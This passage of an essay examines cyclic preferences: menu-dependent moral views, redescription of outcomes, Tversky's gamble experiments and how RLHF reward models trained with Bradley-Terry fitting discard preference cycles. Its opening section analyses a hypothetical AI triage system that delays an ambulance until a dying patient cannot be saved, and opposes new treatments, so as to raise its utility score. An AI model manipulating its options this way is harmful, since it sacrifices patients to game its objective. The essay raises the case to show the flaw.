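Suppose an AI system allocates medical help by maximising this utility function and also controls the ambulances. With all three options available, its highest score is 3, for helping the 10,000. If it delays the ambulance until the dying person is beyond saving, only the other two options remain. The billions' claims then become relevant, and helping them scores 4, so the 10,000 lose their treatment. The system therefore scores higher by removing the option of rescue, even though it would not have chosen the rescue.

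The incentive is worse when the only options are saving the one person and helping the billions. If the system keeps both options available, it saves the one and scores 2. If it lets the chance to save the one lapse, it can help the billions and score 4. Someone it would otherwise have saved then dies so that billions of people can avoid a very slight impairment, which is the trade that the Second Standard View forbids and that the function was meant to rule out.

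This happens because of transitivity. No menu contains both saving the one and relevant help for the billions, because the billions' claims are irrelevant whenever the one can be saved. But relevant help for the billions is better than helping the 10,000, which is better than saving the one, so by transitivity relevant help for the billions ranks above saving the one. An agent that can change the menu can act on that ranking.

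Under the same scoring, the system has a reason not to add options. If a hospital can help only the 10,000 or the billions, its best score is 4. Adding a treatment for the terminal illness would lower its best score to 3, so the system would oppose the treatment even if it cost nothing.

*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) describes a related problem in agents that learn their values. An agent whose decisions affect the values it will later have may avoid asking a question, or ask it in a way it expects to change the answer. In the medical case, the agent manipulates the menu while its utility function stays the same, so protecting the function from modification would not help.

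### A separate scale for each menu

One remedy is to give each menu its own utility function and not compare scores across menus. This is possible because the ranking within each menu is transitive. With all three options available, the scores might be 3 for the 10,000, 2 for the one and 1 for the billions. With only the 10,000 and the billions available, they might be 1 for the 10,000 and 2 for the billions. If scores can't be compared across menus, it makes no sense to say that the system gains by moving from one menu to another.

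The drawback of separate scales is that no single objective ranks plans that change menus, and many ordinary decisions do change them. Buying an ambulance, training a surgeon and funding research into a disease all change which options will be available later. A system with separate scales can choose well from any menu it is given, but it cannot determine whether the ambulance is worth buying.

Developers also can't just use the separate scores as rewards for an ordinary reinforcement learner, because it adds up rewards from different steps and so compares them anyway. They could rescale the scores so that the best option in every menu gets 1. The system would then have no reason to delay the ambulance, because the best score would be 1 either way. But it would also have no reason to send an ambulance when doing so only kept the rescue possible. Developers could instead give it another objective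 for choosing between menus, such as total welfare, but that objective would have to specify how to make the same trade-offs that Aggregate Relevant Claims was designed to handle.

This is a general difficulty with acting on values that depend on a set of options. The instruction "choose the best outcome" is incomplete until someone specifies the set. If the menu is fixed, the obvious set is the available options. But when the agent's first action determines what will be available later, the set could be the options it has at the start or the ones it will have when it makes its final choice, and the best outcome can depend on which set is used.

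Using the options available at the start would remove the worst incentive. Delaying the ambulance and then helping the billions would score only 1, because saving the dying person was also an option and makes the billions' claims irrelevant. But if the ambulance breaks down through no fault of the system and the lost rescue still counts, the system will help the 10,000, whereas under Aggregate Relevant Claims it should now help the billions. Getting both cases right would require the description of the outcome to record whether the system itself made the rescue impossible. This is possible in principle, but the system would then have to judge its own responsibility for what it can no longer do, which is much harder than listing its current options.

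If, as on Kamm's reading, disrespecting the dying person is wrong but isn't a bad outcome to minimise, the rule about relevant claims can limit what the system does without giving it anything to gain from a different menu. The system would still need another way to decide whether to buy the ambulance, and a separate rule against deliberately removing the option of rescue.

### What becomes of transitivity

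Temkin objects that once the outcomes include facts about the menu, transitivity no longer applies to the alternatives people originally wanted to compare. He adds that transitivity may also no longer support his car buyer's method of comparing options two at a time.

Voorhoeve rejects the first point. Transitivity still applies to the redescribed outcomes. It implies, for example, that helping the 10,000 is better than helping the billions when the billions' claims are irrelevant, and that helping the billions is better when their claims are relevant than when they are not. The two versions of helping the billions can never be in the same menu, but Voorhoeve rightly sees nothing incoherent in comparing them. However, an agent that controls the menu will treat such a comparison as a reason to act.

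On the second point, Voorhoeve grants that the view can make decisions more cumbersome. Someone who accepts Aggregate Relevant Claims has to ask whether anyone is dying before choosing between the 10,000 and the billions, which a utilitarian doesn't have to do. But Voorhoeve, like Handfield, cares more about avoiding dead ends, where every option is worse than some other option. Transitivity prevents these, and redescription keeps that benefit.

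Voorhoeve uses the full spectrum to show that comparing pairs also remains useful. Suppose we can cure any one of the groups, and the claims in the first nine options are strong enough to be relevant beside the dying person's, while those in later options are too weak. The ninth option is then better than the eighth, the eighth is better than the seventh, and so on down to the first, which is better than the tenth and every option after it. By transitivity, the ninth is the best of all.

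The example works because someone has already looked at the whole menu and marked which claims are relevant. If each comparison shows only two options, with no information about the rest, the result depends on the order of the comparisons. In Voorhoeve's smaller example, comparing the one with the 10,000 first leaves the 10,000, who then lose to the billions. Comparing the 10,000 with the billions first leaves the billions, who then lose to the one. Comparing the one with the billions first leaves the one, who then loses to the 10,000. Only this last order gives the answer the view recommends when all three options are available.

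### If any redescription is allowed

The worry about Voorhoeve's method is that if we can describe outcomes however we like, we can make any set of preferences transitive, and transitivity no longer rules anything out.

Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, illustrates this with Herb, an investor who wants only the highest return on his money. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, simply because he hates the idea of some of them when certain others are on offer. This cycle looks irrational, but it disappears if Herb treats Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Renault and Fiat-when-the-alternative-is-Volkswagen as different outcomes, and ranks the first at the top and the second at the bottom. The same method removes any other cycle.

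The AI researcher Rohin Shah makes a parallel argument about AI agents in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). Take any policy, meaning a rule that says what the agent does after each possible history. Now define a utility function that gives 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 whenever it does anything else:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

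The agent gets the maximum at every step, so it maximises this function whatever it does. The same construction works for a robot that constantly twitches and for an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with "A". Shah concludes that we cannot infer that a system has goals from the fact that it maximises some utility function. That fact is more informative if utility depends only on the state of the world at a particular time, because such a function cannot reward an action simply for being the one the policy picked. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function will have that form, and a function of that form would leave out things that people care about.

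*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by AI Impacts, accepts that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, but leaves open that systems may become more goal-directed as they become more coherent. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* (2019), a reply to Shah, also accepts the argument, but suggests that a utility function is informative rather than empty if it describes or predicts a system's behaviour more efficiently than an account of the system's mechanism would.

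Aggregate Relevant Claims does well on this test. A spectrum of 26 illnesses has more than 67 million possible menus of two or more options. We can predict the choice from any of them if we know the strength of a claim in each group, the size of each group and one threshold for relevance. Shah's function needs a separate entry for every history, and we can't use it to predict choices until someone has supplied the policy.

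Shah also distinguishes a system that one can model as maximising a utility function from one that explicitly represents a utility function and maximises it. A doctor who follows Aggregate Relevant Claims with every menu makes the choices in the table, so the four numbers represent those choices. That doesn't mean the doctor would want to delay an ambulance. An AI system that plans ahead to make the number as high as possible would want to delay it, even though it makes the same choice as the doctor from each of the four menus.

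### Broome's limit

Testing for efficiency can't tell us which redescriptions are legitimate, since a simple rule can be silly. John Broome proposed a stricter limit in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*, with the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. Maurice can say that cowardly and non-cowardly stays at home are different outcomes, just as Herb does with his Fiat shares.

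Broome's principle is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An alternative version lets people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like but requires them to be indifferent between outcomes that do not differ in this way. Cowardice may give Maurice a reason to prefer one stay at home to the other. Herb's redescription fails this test because Volkswagen being on offer does not make a Fiat share a worse investment. Shah's function also fails, because the fact that a policy picks an action is no reason to prefer that action.

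Broome's standard is stricter than Voorhoeve's test, which depends only on what a moral view itself treats as grounds for choice. Under Broome's standard, the relevance of the billions' claims can be part of the outcome only if it really gives people a reason to prefer one version of helping them to the other. Whoever writes the objective therefore has to decide whether something like Aggregate Relevant Claims is correct before using it to describe the outcomes, and consistency alone is not enough to decide that.

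Filipović thinks Broome's limit is also hard to apply. Suppose Maurice decides against staying at home because he would end up watching a documentary about mountains, which would feel silly after he had refused to go to them. To know whether this feeling makes the outcomes different, we must know whether it changes their value. But that seems to depend on whether Maurice is right to treat them as different.

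The philosopher James Dreier proposed a test that relies on Maurice's own preferences instead. As Mamou explains in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018), Dreier would ask whether Maurice prefers mountaineering or staying at home when the alternative is Rome. Maurice can never face that choice, because if mountaineering is available, the alternative to staying at home is no longer Rome. Mamou objects that such hypothetical preferences are neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a cycle. For instance, someone's cycle might depend on how they feel about turning down home for Rome, and then Dreier's question would be about the wrong pair.

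An agent that can change its menu, though, can act on such preferences. The medical system never faces a single menu containing both the rescue and relevant help for the billions, but it can choose between sending the ambulance and delaying it. Developers could therefore check a redescription by asking which of two outcomes from different menus the system would try to bring about. If they would be appalled to see it pursue that outcome, the utility function is the wrong objective, even if it reproduces every choice they wanted.

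Filipović would stop redescribing outcomes to save transitivity and accept that rationality requires it in some domains but not in others. Transitivity would be required for Herb's investments, since he cares only about the return and returns are numbers. If it isn't required in triage, a rule that takes the whole menu as input could still determine each choice, but developers could not assume that some utility function over the original outcomes would reproduce those choices.

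## Tversky's gambles: do people's choices really form cycles?

The cycles described so far come from judgments about imagined populations, pains and illnesses. Psychologists have also looked for cycles in choices that people make for real money. The best-known experiment is in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), by the psychologist Amos Tversky, and it used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
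|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each gamble appeared on a card that gave the prize in dollars but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Participants therefore couldn't calculate the average payouts, and differences in probability were harder to judge than differences in prize.

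Tversky expected some people to follow a simple rule, which he called a lexicographic semiorder. Under this rule, people choose the gamble with the better chance of winning if the chances differ by more than some threshold, and otherwise choose the one with the larger prize. Someone with a threshold of 2/24 would choose A over C and C over E for the larger prizes, but E over A for the better chance.

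These preferences have the same structure as the "more ertnog" relation, with chance in place of height and prize in place of mass. E's better chance of winning doesn't affect the choice between E and D, but it decides the choice between E and A. The factors that matter therefore vary from pair to pair within one person's judgment, as the essentially comparative view allows. The other gambles on the menu don't affect the comparison, so the evaluation is only pair-relative.

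Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce reliable cycles, not how common they are, so he first looked for people likely to have them. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose three times between each pair of neighbouring gambles and three times between A and E. Eight mostly took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred E to A, and Tversky invited them back. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs. Tversky mixed in other gambles to make earlier answers harder to remember, and at the end of each session participants played one of their chosen gambles for money.

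Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices, all in the direction Tversky predicted. One participant, for example, chose A over C 70% of the time, C over E 60% of the time, and E over A 85% of the time. By Tversky's statistical test, the violations of transitivity were significant for five participants.

The rate depends heavily on the spacing of the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when Tversky doubled the steps in probability.

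In a second experiment, Tversky asked 36 students to choose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. He told them that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. He then selected 15 of the students and fitted a new set of applicants to each one's apparent threshold. About 31% of these students' triples of choices were intransitive, compared with the 20% he would have expected from people with transitive preferences who sometimes chose inconsistently.

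People can also form cycles without ignoring anything. Suppose someone compares two gambles on each dimension, weighs each difference, and adds up the results. If a difference of *n* steps in probability counts for *n*² and a difference of *n* steps in prize counts for 1.5*n*, the larger prize wins between neighbours, by 1.5 to 1. But A and C are two steps apart, so the better chance wins, by 4 to 3. A therefore beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Tversky proved that with three or more dimensions, this method guarantees transitivity only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. In that case, scoring each option separately would give the same choices.

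### A test that allows preferences to change

Majority choices over five weeks can form a cycle even if the person's ranking is transitive at every moment. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), illustrate this with a student who lets his adviser choose where they meet. On Mondays she teaches near the alumni center, on Wednesdays near the library and on Fridays near the coffee shop, and she always picks the closer of the two places he offers. Another student's adviser has different habits:

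| Choice | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni center over library | 2/3 | 0.9 |
| Library over coffee shop | 2/3 | 0.9 |
| Coffee shop over alumni center | 2/3 | 0.3 |
| Sum | 2 | 2.1 |

The test uses the same reasoning as Eckersley's bound on probabilities over moral rankings. A transitive ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences in the table, so the three proportions cannot add up to more than 2, however often the ranking changes.

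The first adviser passes this test even though her majority choices form a cycle. The second adviser's majority choices form a ranking, with the alumni center first and the coffee shop last, but he fails the test, so no mixture of transitive rankings could produce his choices.

Neither result is conclusive about an individual. The second adviser might have that fixed ranking and make mistakes 10% of the time in the first two comparisons and 30% of the time in the third. Someone whose preferences form a stable cycle, but who picked the option they liked less a third of the time, would choose in the same proportions as the first adviser and so pass the test.

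Five gambles form ten groups of three, and a cycle can run in either direction, so there are 20 such inequalities. With up to five options, any set of proportions that satisfies them all could have come from a mixture of transitive rankings.

For the participant who usually chose A over C, C over E and E over A, the three choice rates sum to 0.70 + 0.60 + 0.85 = 2.15. This is above the limit of 2, and five other inequalities fail too, but the violations are small enough that chance could easily explain them (p = 0.34). Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation for only one of Tversky's eight participants, who chose A over D 60% of the time, D over E every time, and E over A 75% of the time, for a sum of 2.35.

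They then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, using Tversky's gambles at 2007 prices and two new sets. Of the 54 sets of choices, only two violated the inequalities significantly, and both came from the same person. At the 5% level, one would expect two or three by chance. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) have since tested language models on Tversky's gambles in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*.

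### Later estimates

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, dispute the conclusion that nearly everyone is transitive. They reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, comparing transitive models with models that predict cycles rather than testing only whether the transitive models could be rejected. In the three replications that did not screen participants, the best-supported model for 19 of the 77 people, about a quarter, violates both the majority test and the sum-to-2 test. None of the 19 came from the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues, so the rate varies widely even between studies with nearly the same gambles.

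They also used some of each person's choices to predict whether a separate set would show a cycle. The evidence favoured a model with cyclic majority choices for 20 of the 29 people they predicted would show a cycle, but for only five of the other 31. Cycles caused by random errors could not be predicted like this, but cycles from a stable mixture of transitive rankings could be, because majority choices can form a cycle even when every momentary preference is transitive.

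Most of the people with cycles seem to have weighed all the differences, including small ones. Among people whose majority choices violated transitivity, a model that weighs every difference had stronger support for 31, while the threshold rule, which ignores small differences, had stronger support for only four. The cycles are therefore harder to dismiss as a failure to notice small differences in probability.

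Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) use response times to separate preferences from noise. People usually take longer to choose when they are nearly indifferent, so a cycle of quick choices is hard to explain as a series of near-ties. In two existing data sets, preferences were nontransitive in 19% and 14% of the possible cycles for which the method could reveal them. These are percentages of cycles, not of people.

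Tests of regret theory, on which people choose partly to avoid regretting the option they turned down, have given weaker results. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured how each participant responded to regret and designed choices that should have produced a cycle in that person, but they found very few cycles. Earlier experiments had found more, which the economists Starmer and Sugden attributed to anticipated regret. Humphrey argues that event-splitting explains part of the pattern better. An outcome tends to carry more weight when the experimenter lists it as two separate events.

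The evidence suggests that a minority of people have stable cycles in choices designed to produce them. We can infer little from it about how often cycles occur in other choices.

### Moral judgments and AI annotators

The evidence on moral trade-offs is thinner. In the survey that Voorhoeve cites, only a minority endorsed both judgments behind the medical cycle. For pain, Temkin estimates that more than 95% of the people in his audiences give each of his two answers, which implies that more than 90% give both.

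But Temkin's audiences answer one general question that stands for every step in the series, and their answers could differ if they were asked about each step separately. In a cycle of 20 comparisons, a transitive ranking can satisfy 19. If every member of an audience had such a ranking, and the rejected comparisons were spread evenly across the cycle, 95% of the audience could still agree with each comparison. To find out how many people hold the whole cycle, one would have to ask the same people about every comparison.

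Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they ask annotators which of two responses is better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest in which ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one response much better, and 59% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The other comparisons may not all have been reversals, since annotators could also answer "about the same".

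Inconsistency on this scale can easily create apparent cycles. Suppose an annotator has a fixed ranking of three responses but picks the wrong one with probability *e* in any comparison. Two answers to the same question agree if both are right or both are wrong, so an agreement rate of 68% means that

(1 − *e*)² + *e*² = 0.68

which gives *e* = 0.2, if errors are the minority. If the annotator compares each pair once, the answers form a cycle with probability

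0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

About one triple in six would therefore look cyclic even though the annotator's ranking was transitive. Random guessing would raise this only to one in four. So when each pair is judged only once, a cycle is very weak evidence of cyclic values.

### Error or value?

If a system learning from someone's choices keeps finding the same cycle, one view is that it should treat the cycle as a mistake. Most of Tversky's participants said that people are and should be transitive, and some found it hard to believe that their own choices were not. Tversky also cites a 1965 study by MacCrimmon suggesting that people who see their own intransitive choices tend to revise them. Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, argue more generally that people are fairly good at defining rational axioms but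 rather bad at following them. They would therefore align AI systems with explicit axioms where possible, instead of with observed behaviour.

Even if the cycle is a mistake, transitivity does not determine which choice to correct. Someone might take the larger prize in every pair except A and E. Reversing that one choice would remove the cycle with the fewest changes and rank A first. But if the person really wants the highest average payout, and takes the larger prize only because small differences in probability are hard to see, the ranking should be the opposite, with E first.

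On the other view, some cycles express what people value after careful thought. One student said he must have made a mistake when Tversky's interviewer showed him his intransitive choices between applicants. But when he heard the threshold rule explained, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices". He endorsed both transitivity and a rule that violates it, so his endorsement of transitivity doesn't show which one he would keep.

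Tversky doubted that the behaviour was necessarily irrational, because a shortcut can save effort and usually give good results. But this defends the shortcut as an approximation to a "true preference", so it is a reason to look for that preference rather than keep the cycle. The moral cases are better candidates for cyclic values that people hold after reflection. Temkin has thought about his judgments on pain for decades, knows that they conflict with transitivity, and still finds each of them hard to give up.

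Or the person's preferences may be transitive but change with circumstances, as the first adviser's do. Suppose her student offers her each of the three pairs of places 30 times. The best fixed ranking of the places predicts only 50 of her 90 choices, while a function that records which place she usually prefers in each pair predicts 60. A system that knew where she was teaching would predict all 90, so neither correcting the cycle nor treating it as her considered view would serve her well.

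Researchers could separate these explanations by asking about all the pairs in one sitting and repeating the whole set on other days. Independent errors would produce different cycles, or none, each time. Changing preferences would produce a transitive ranking within each sitting, but the ranking would change from day to day. If the same cycle returned every time, researchers could make the comparison easier, for example by printing the probabilities and average payouts on the cards. If the cycle then disappeared, it probably resulted from a shortcut.

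If the cycle survived, the next step would be to show it to the person without calling it a mistake, along with the arguments for transitivity and for letting different factors matter in different comparisons. If the person dropped one judgment, and dropped the same one again weeks later, that would show which judgment the system should correct. If they kept all three and could explain why a factor mattered in one comparison but not in another, that would be good evidence of a comparative value. MacCrimmon's finding that people tend to revise their choices favours the error view, but people may also revise a choice because they are embarrassed to look inconsistent, so whether a revision lasts is more informative than whether they make one.

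## Training a reward model on cyclic comparisons

Developers who train language models on human preferences rarely find out whether a cycle in their data reflects a mistake or the annotators' values. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators choose between two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices to score each response. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. An annotator might follow something like Tversky's threshold rule, choosing the more accurate response when the difference in accuracy is large and the better-written one when it is small. This rule can produce cyclic preferences, which a single score per response cannot reproduce. What happens to the cycle depends on how the developers fit the scores and whether they clean the data first.

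### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response y a score r(y), and assumes that the chance of an annotator choosing one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y beats y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each wins half the time. A response that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%.

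Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) derive this formula in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* from a person whose preferences are complete and transitive but who perceives each response's value with random error. Inconsistent choices are therefore always noise in this model. The formula also makes odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 2, then A must beat C at 27 to 2, or about 93% of the time.

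Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

loss = −average of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

A comparison contributes 0.13 to this average if the winner scores two points higher than the loser, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

In practice, a neural network computes the scores from the text, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared. The formula's effect on a cycle is easier to see if each response instead has its own adjustable score and annotators compare every pair equally often. The loss is then lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, because if a response won more often than predicted, raising its score would lower the loss. The fitted scores therefore depend on how often each response won, but not on which responses it beat.

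Training a reward model on a symmetric cycle of preferences erases the cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. Each response wins 2/3 of its comparisons with one rival and 1/3 with the other, for a total of 1. Equal scores predict 1/2 and 1/2, which also add up to 1, so training makes all three scores equal. The scores would be the same if the cycle ran in the opposite direction or if the annotators had no preferences at all. The average loss is 0.693, the same as for random guessing, while a pairwise preference function that recorded the three proportions would achieve 0.637.

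### An uneven cycle

Suppose instead that A beats B with probability 0.9, B beats C with probability 0.6, and C beats A with probability 0.7. These probabilities add up to 2.2. A person with a transitive ranking can contribute at most 2 to the sum, so no mixture of transitive rankings can produce this total. A person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can contribute 3, so if nobody makes mistakes, at least a fifth of the choices must come from people with these cyclic preferences.

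One can find approximate scores by hand. Subtracting one half from each probability gives the margin by which one response beats another: 0.4 for A over B, 0.1 for B over C, and 0.2 for C over A. Each response's score is the average of its margins against all three responses, counting zero for its margin against itself:

- A: (0.4 − 0.2)/3 = 0.067
- B: (0.1 − 0.4)/3 = −0.1
- C: (0.2 − 0.1)/3 = 0.033

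The scores rank A first, C second and B last. This agrees with the annotators that A is better than B, but reverses their other two judgments. Subtracting the score differences from the margins shows what the scores leave out:

| Comparison | Probability | Margin | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.233 |
| B over C | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.133 | 0.233 |
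| C over A | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.033 | 0.233 |

The remainder is 0.233 at every step from A to B to C and back to A. It accounts for 78% of the sum of the annotators' squared margins, and the score differences account for the other 22%.

Actual Bradley-Terry training gives nearly the same result on a different scale. The scores are 0.275 for A, 0.138 for C and −0.413 for B. These give predicted win rates of 67% for A over B, 63% for C over B and 53% for A over C. If annotators really chose at those rates, their choices would contain no cycle, but training on them would produce exactly the same reward model.

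The next stage of training can turn this small lead for A into a large one. Developers usually penalise the language model for moving away from its original behaviour. Zeng and colleagues explain that the best policy under such a penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the three responses start out equally likely and β is 0.05, the trained model produces A 94% of the time, C 6% of the time and B almost never, even though annotators shown A and C would choose C 70% of the time.

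A's lead also depends on B. If the annotators had compared only A and C, C would have the higher score. Including B puts A ahead because A beats B easily, while C usually loses to B. If annotators compare A and C more than 1.25 times as often as they compare the other pairs, C overtakes A, even though the probabilities stay the same. A finished reward model scores each response on its own, but those scores depend on which alternatives the developers included in the training data, and how often.

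### The transitive and cyclic parts

One can split any set of pairwise margins in this way. For responses i and j,

margin(i, j) = score(i) − score(j) + remainder(i, j)

where each response's remainders add up to zero. The score differences are the transitive part of the preferences and the remainders are the cyclic part. The split is unique once the scores are set to average zero, because averaging both sides over every j leaves only score(i) on the right. Each score must therefore be the response's average margin.

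*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of this result, taken from Balduzzi and colleagues' work on games. It represents each response as a list of numbers, so that the preference between two responses is a function of their lists, and averages over all possible opponents instead of a fixed set. It also measures preferences by log-odds, which in the Bradley-Terry model are the differences between scores. On that scale, the uneven example has scores of 0.45 for A, 0.15 for C and −0.60 for B, and a circulation of 1.15.

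The order is the same here, but it can depend on the scale. Suppose A beats B 99% of the time, C beats A 70% and C beats B 80%. Averaging the probability margins ranks C first, as expected, since C beats both rivals. Averaging log-odds ranks A first, because that scale gives great weight to a nearly unanimous win. "The transitive part" of a set of preferences therefore means little unless the scale is specified.

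With probability margins, the scores are rescaled Borda counts. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. In the uneven example, annotators give A an average of 1.2 points, C 1.1 and B 0.7. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 3 gives the scores above. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) shows how to extend the Borda count to data in which some pairs have few or no comparisons, by choosing the scores whose differences fit the margins with the least total squared error. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, cite a proof that Bradley-Terry training with a penalty on large scores also produces the Borda ranking.

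Preferences can have a cyclic part without forming a cycle. Suppose three in five annotators rank the responses A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C. The majority preferences are transitive, with A at the top. But B averages 1.4 points per annotator and A averages 1.2, so the scores put B first, and the remainder is a circulation of 0.167. A cycle appears only when the circulation is stronger than every score difference that opposes it.

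After separating the two parts, a developer can keep both. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) does this by adding a cyclic component to the Bradley-Terry model, and Huang and colleagues do the same for reward models.

### When majority preferences fit a reward model

A weaker requirement than Bradley-Terry's is that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if no pair is tied, such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Each response in a cycle would have to score higher than itself, which is impossible. If there is no cycle, giving each response one point for every response it beats produces such scores.

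They also show that checking groups of three is enough to tell whether a cycle exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and so on until the last option beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle of three. If A beats C, leaving out B gives a cycle one step shorter. Repeating this eventually produces a cycle of three.

The theorem is about whether suitable scores exist, and training may not find them. If three of five annotators rank the responses A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, the majority preferences contain no cycle, so scores that respect every majority exist. But Bradley-Terry training on all five annotators' choices puts B first, although a majority prefers A to each of its rivals. The network's design can cause further errors. Nasipuri and colleagues describe earlier results showing that a reward model that computes each score as a weighted sum of fixed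 features can give the lower score to a response that every annotator preferred.

Liu, Long and colleagues then ask how common cycles are. Their standard example is the Condorcet paradox, in which a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. This produces the symmetric cycle above. When they drew the shares of the six possible rankings at random, about 6% of the draws gave a cycle.

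The number of possible cycles grows quickly with the number of responses. If three annotators each rank the responses at random, any given three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Ten responses contain 120 groups of three, so they would form between six and seven cycles on average. Liu, Long and colleagues prove that with three or more annotators and n responses, the probability of a cycle is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for positive constants c₁ and c₂, so it approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows.

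Their result also covers annotators who tend to agree. In what they call the Luce model, each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to its weight, then a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights can differ, but they must stay within fixed limits as the number of responses grows.

They conclude that reward models will fail to capture human preferences with high probability, but the Luce model is an odd basis for that conclusion. Under it, the chance that an annotator ranks response i above response j is exactly

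weight(i) / (weight(i) + weight(j))

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of each weight as the score. A reward model can therefore represent the whole population's preferences perfectly. The cycles arise because a fixed number of annotators is a small sample. As responses multiply within fixed limits, more and more of them have nearly equal weights, and the majority of a small group will often get their order wrong. For a fixed set of responses with different weights, asking enough people would make the cycles disappear.

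The Condorcet paradox is different because its cycle remains no matter how many people you ask, and no choice of weights in the Luce model can produce that cycle. The theorem is good evidence that the majority votes of small groups of annotators contain cycles, but much weaker evidence that the preferences of whole populations do.

### Disagreement and comparative value

These cycles come from disagreement between annotators, not from comparative values. Liu, Long and colleagues assume that every annotator has a strict ranking of all the responses, so each person's preference between A and B stays the same whatever else is available. Someone who held the internal aspects view could accept all their results, because the cycles only require people to disagree about how good each response is.

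A reward model's training data usually can't show whether a cycle comes from disagreement between people or from cyclic preferences that each person holds. Each record contains a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. If people were divided equally among the three rankings of the Condorcet paradox, they would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time. People who all held that cycle but picked the wrong response a third of the time would produce the same proportions. A reward model trained on either group's choices would give A, B and C equal scores.

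If the cycle comes from disagreement between groups, developers could train a separate reward model for each group, which might fit that group well, or treat the cycle as a political problem of how to combine the groups' rankings fairly. Neither approach helps if each person's values are cyclic, because even a reward model for a single person would have to discard the cycle. To find out which is the case, developers would need to record who made each choice and ask the same person about all three pairs.

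### Removing cycles from the data

Developers who train reward models at scale mostly treat cycles as a problem with the data. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million comparisons from public sources and trained eight Bradley-Terry reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. They acknowledge that human preferences are often intransitive and depend on context. In their experience, cycles typically arise when responses are nearly tied, when a subjective question has several defensible best answers, or when different groups of annotators disagree.

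Their main check uses a "gold" reward model that they trained only on human-verified comparisons. They keep a label if it matches the judgment of the gold model and of either a second reward model or a group of language models acting as judges. They write that when the original labels form a cycle that contradicts the gold model, the offending labels are "corrected or down-weighted". They only describe keeping, relabeling, discarding or flipping labels, so "down-weighted" seems to mean discarded.

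The check removes cycles even though none of these steps tests for them directly. The gold model gives each response one score, so labels that all agree with its scores cannot form a cycle. The check would therefore remove at least one judgment from a sincere cyclic preference, just as it would remove a careless mistake.

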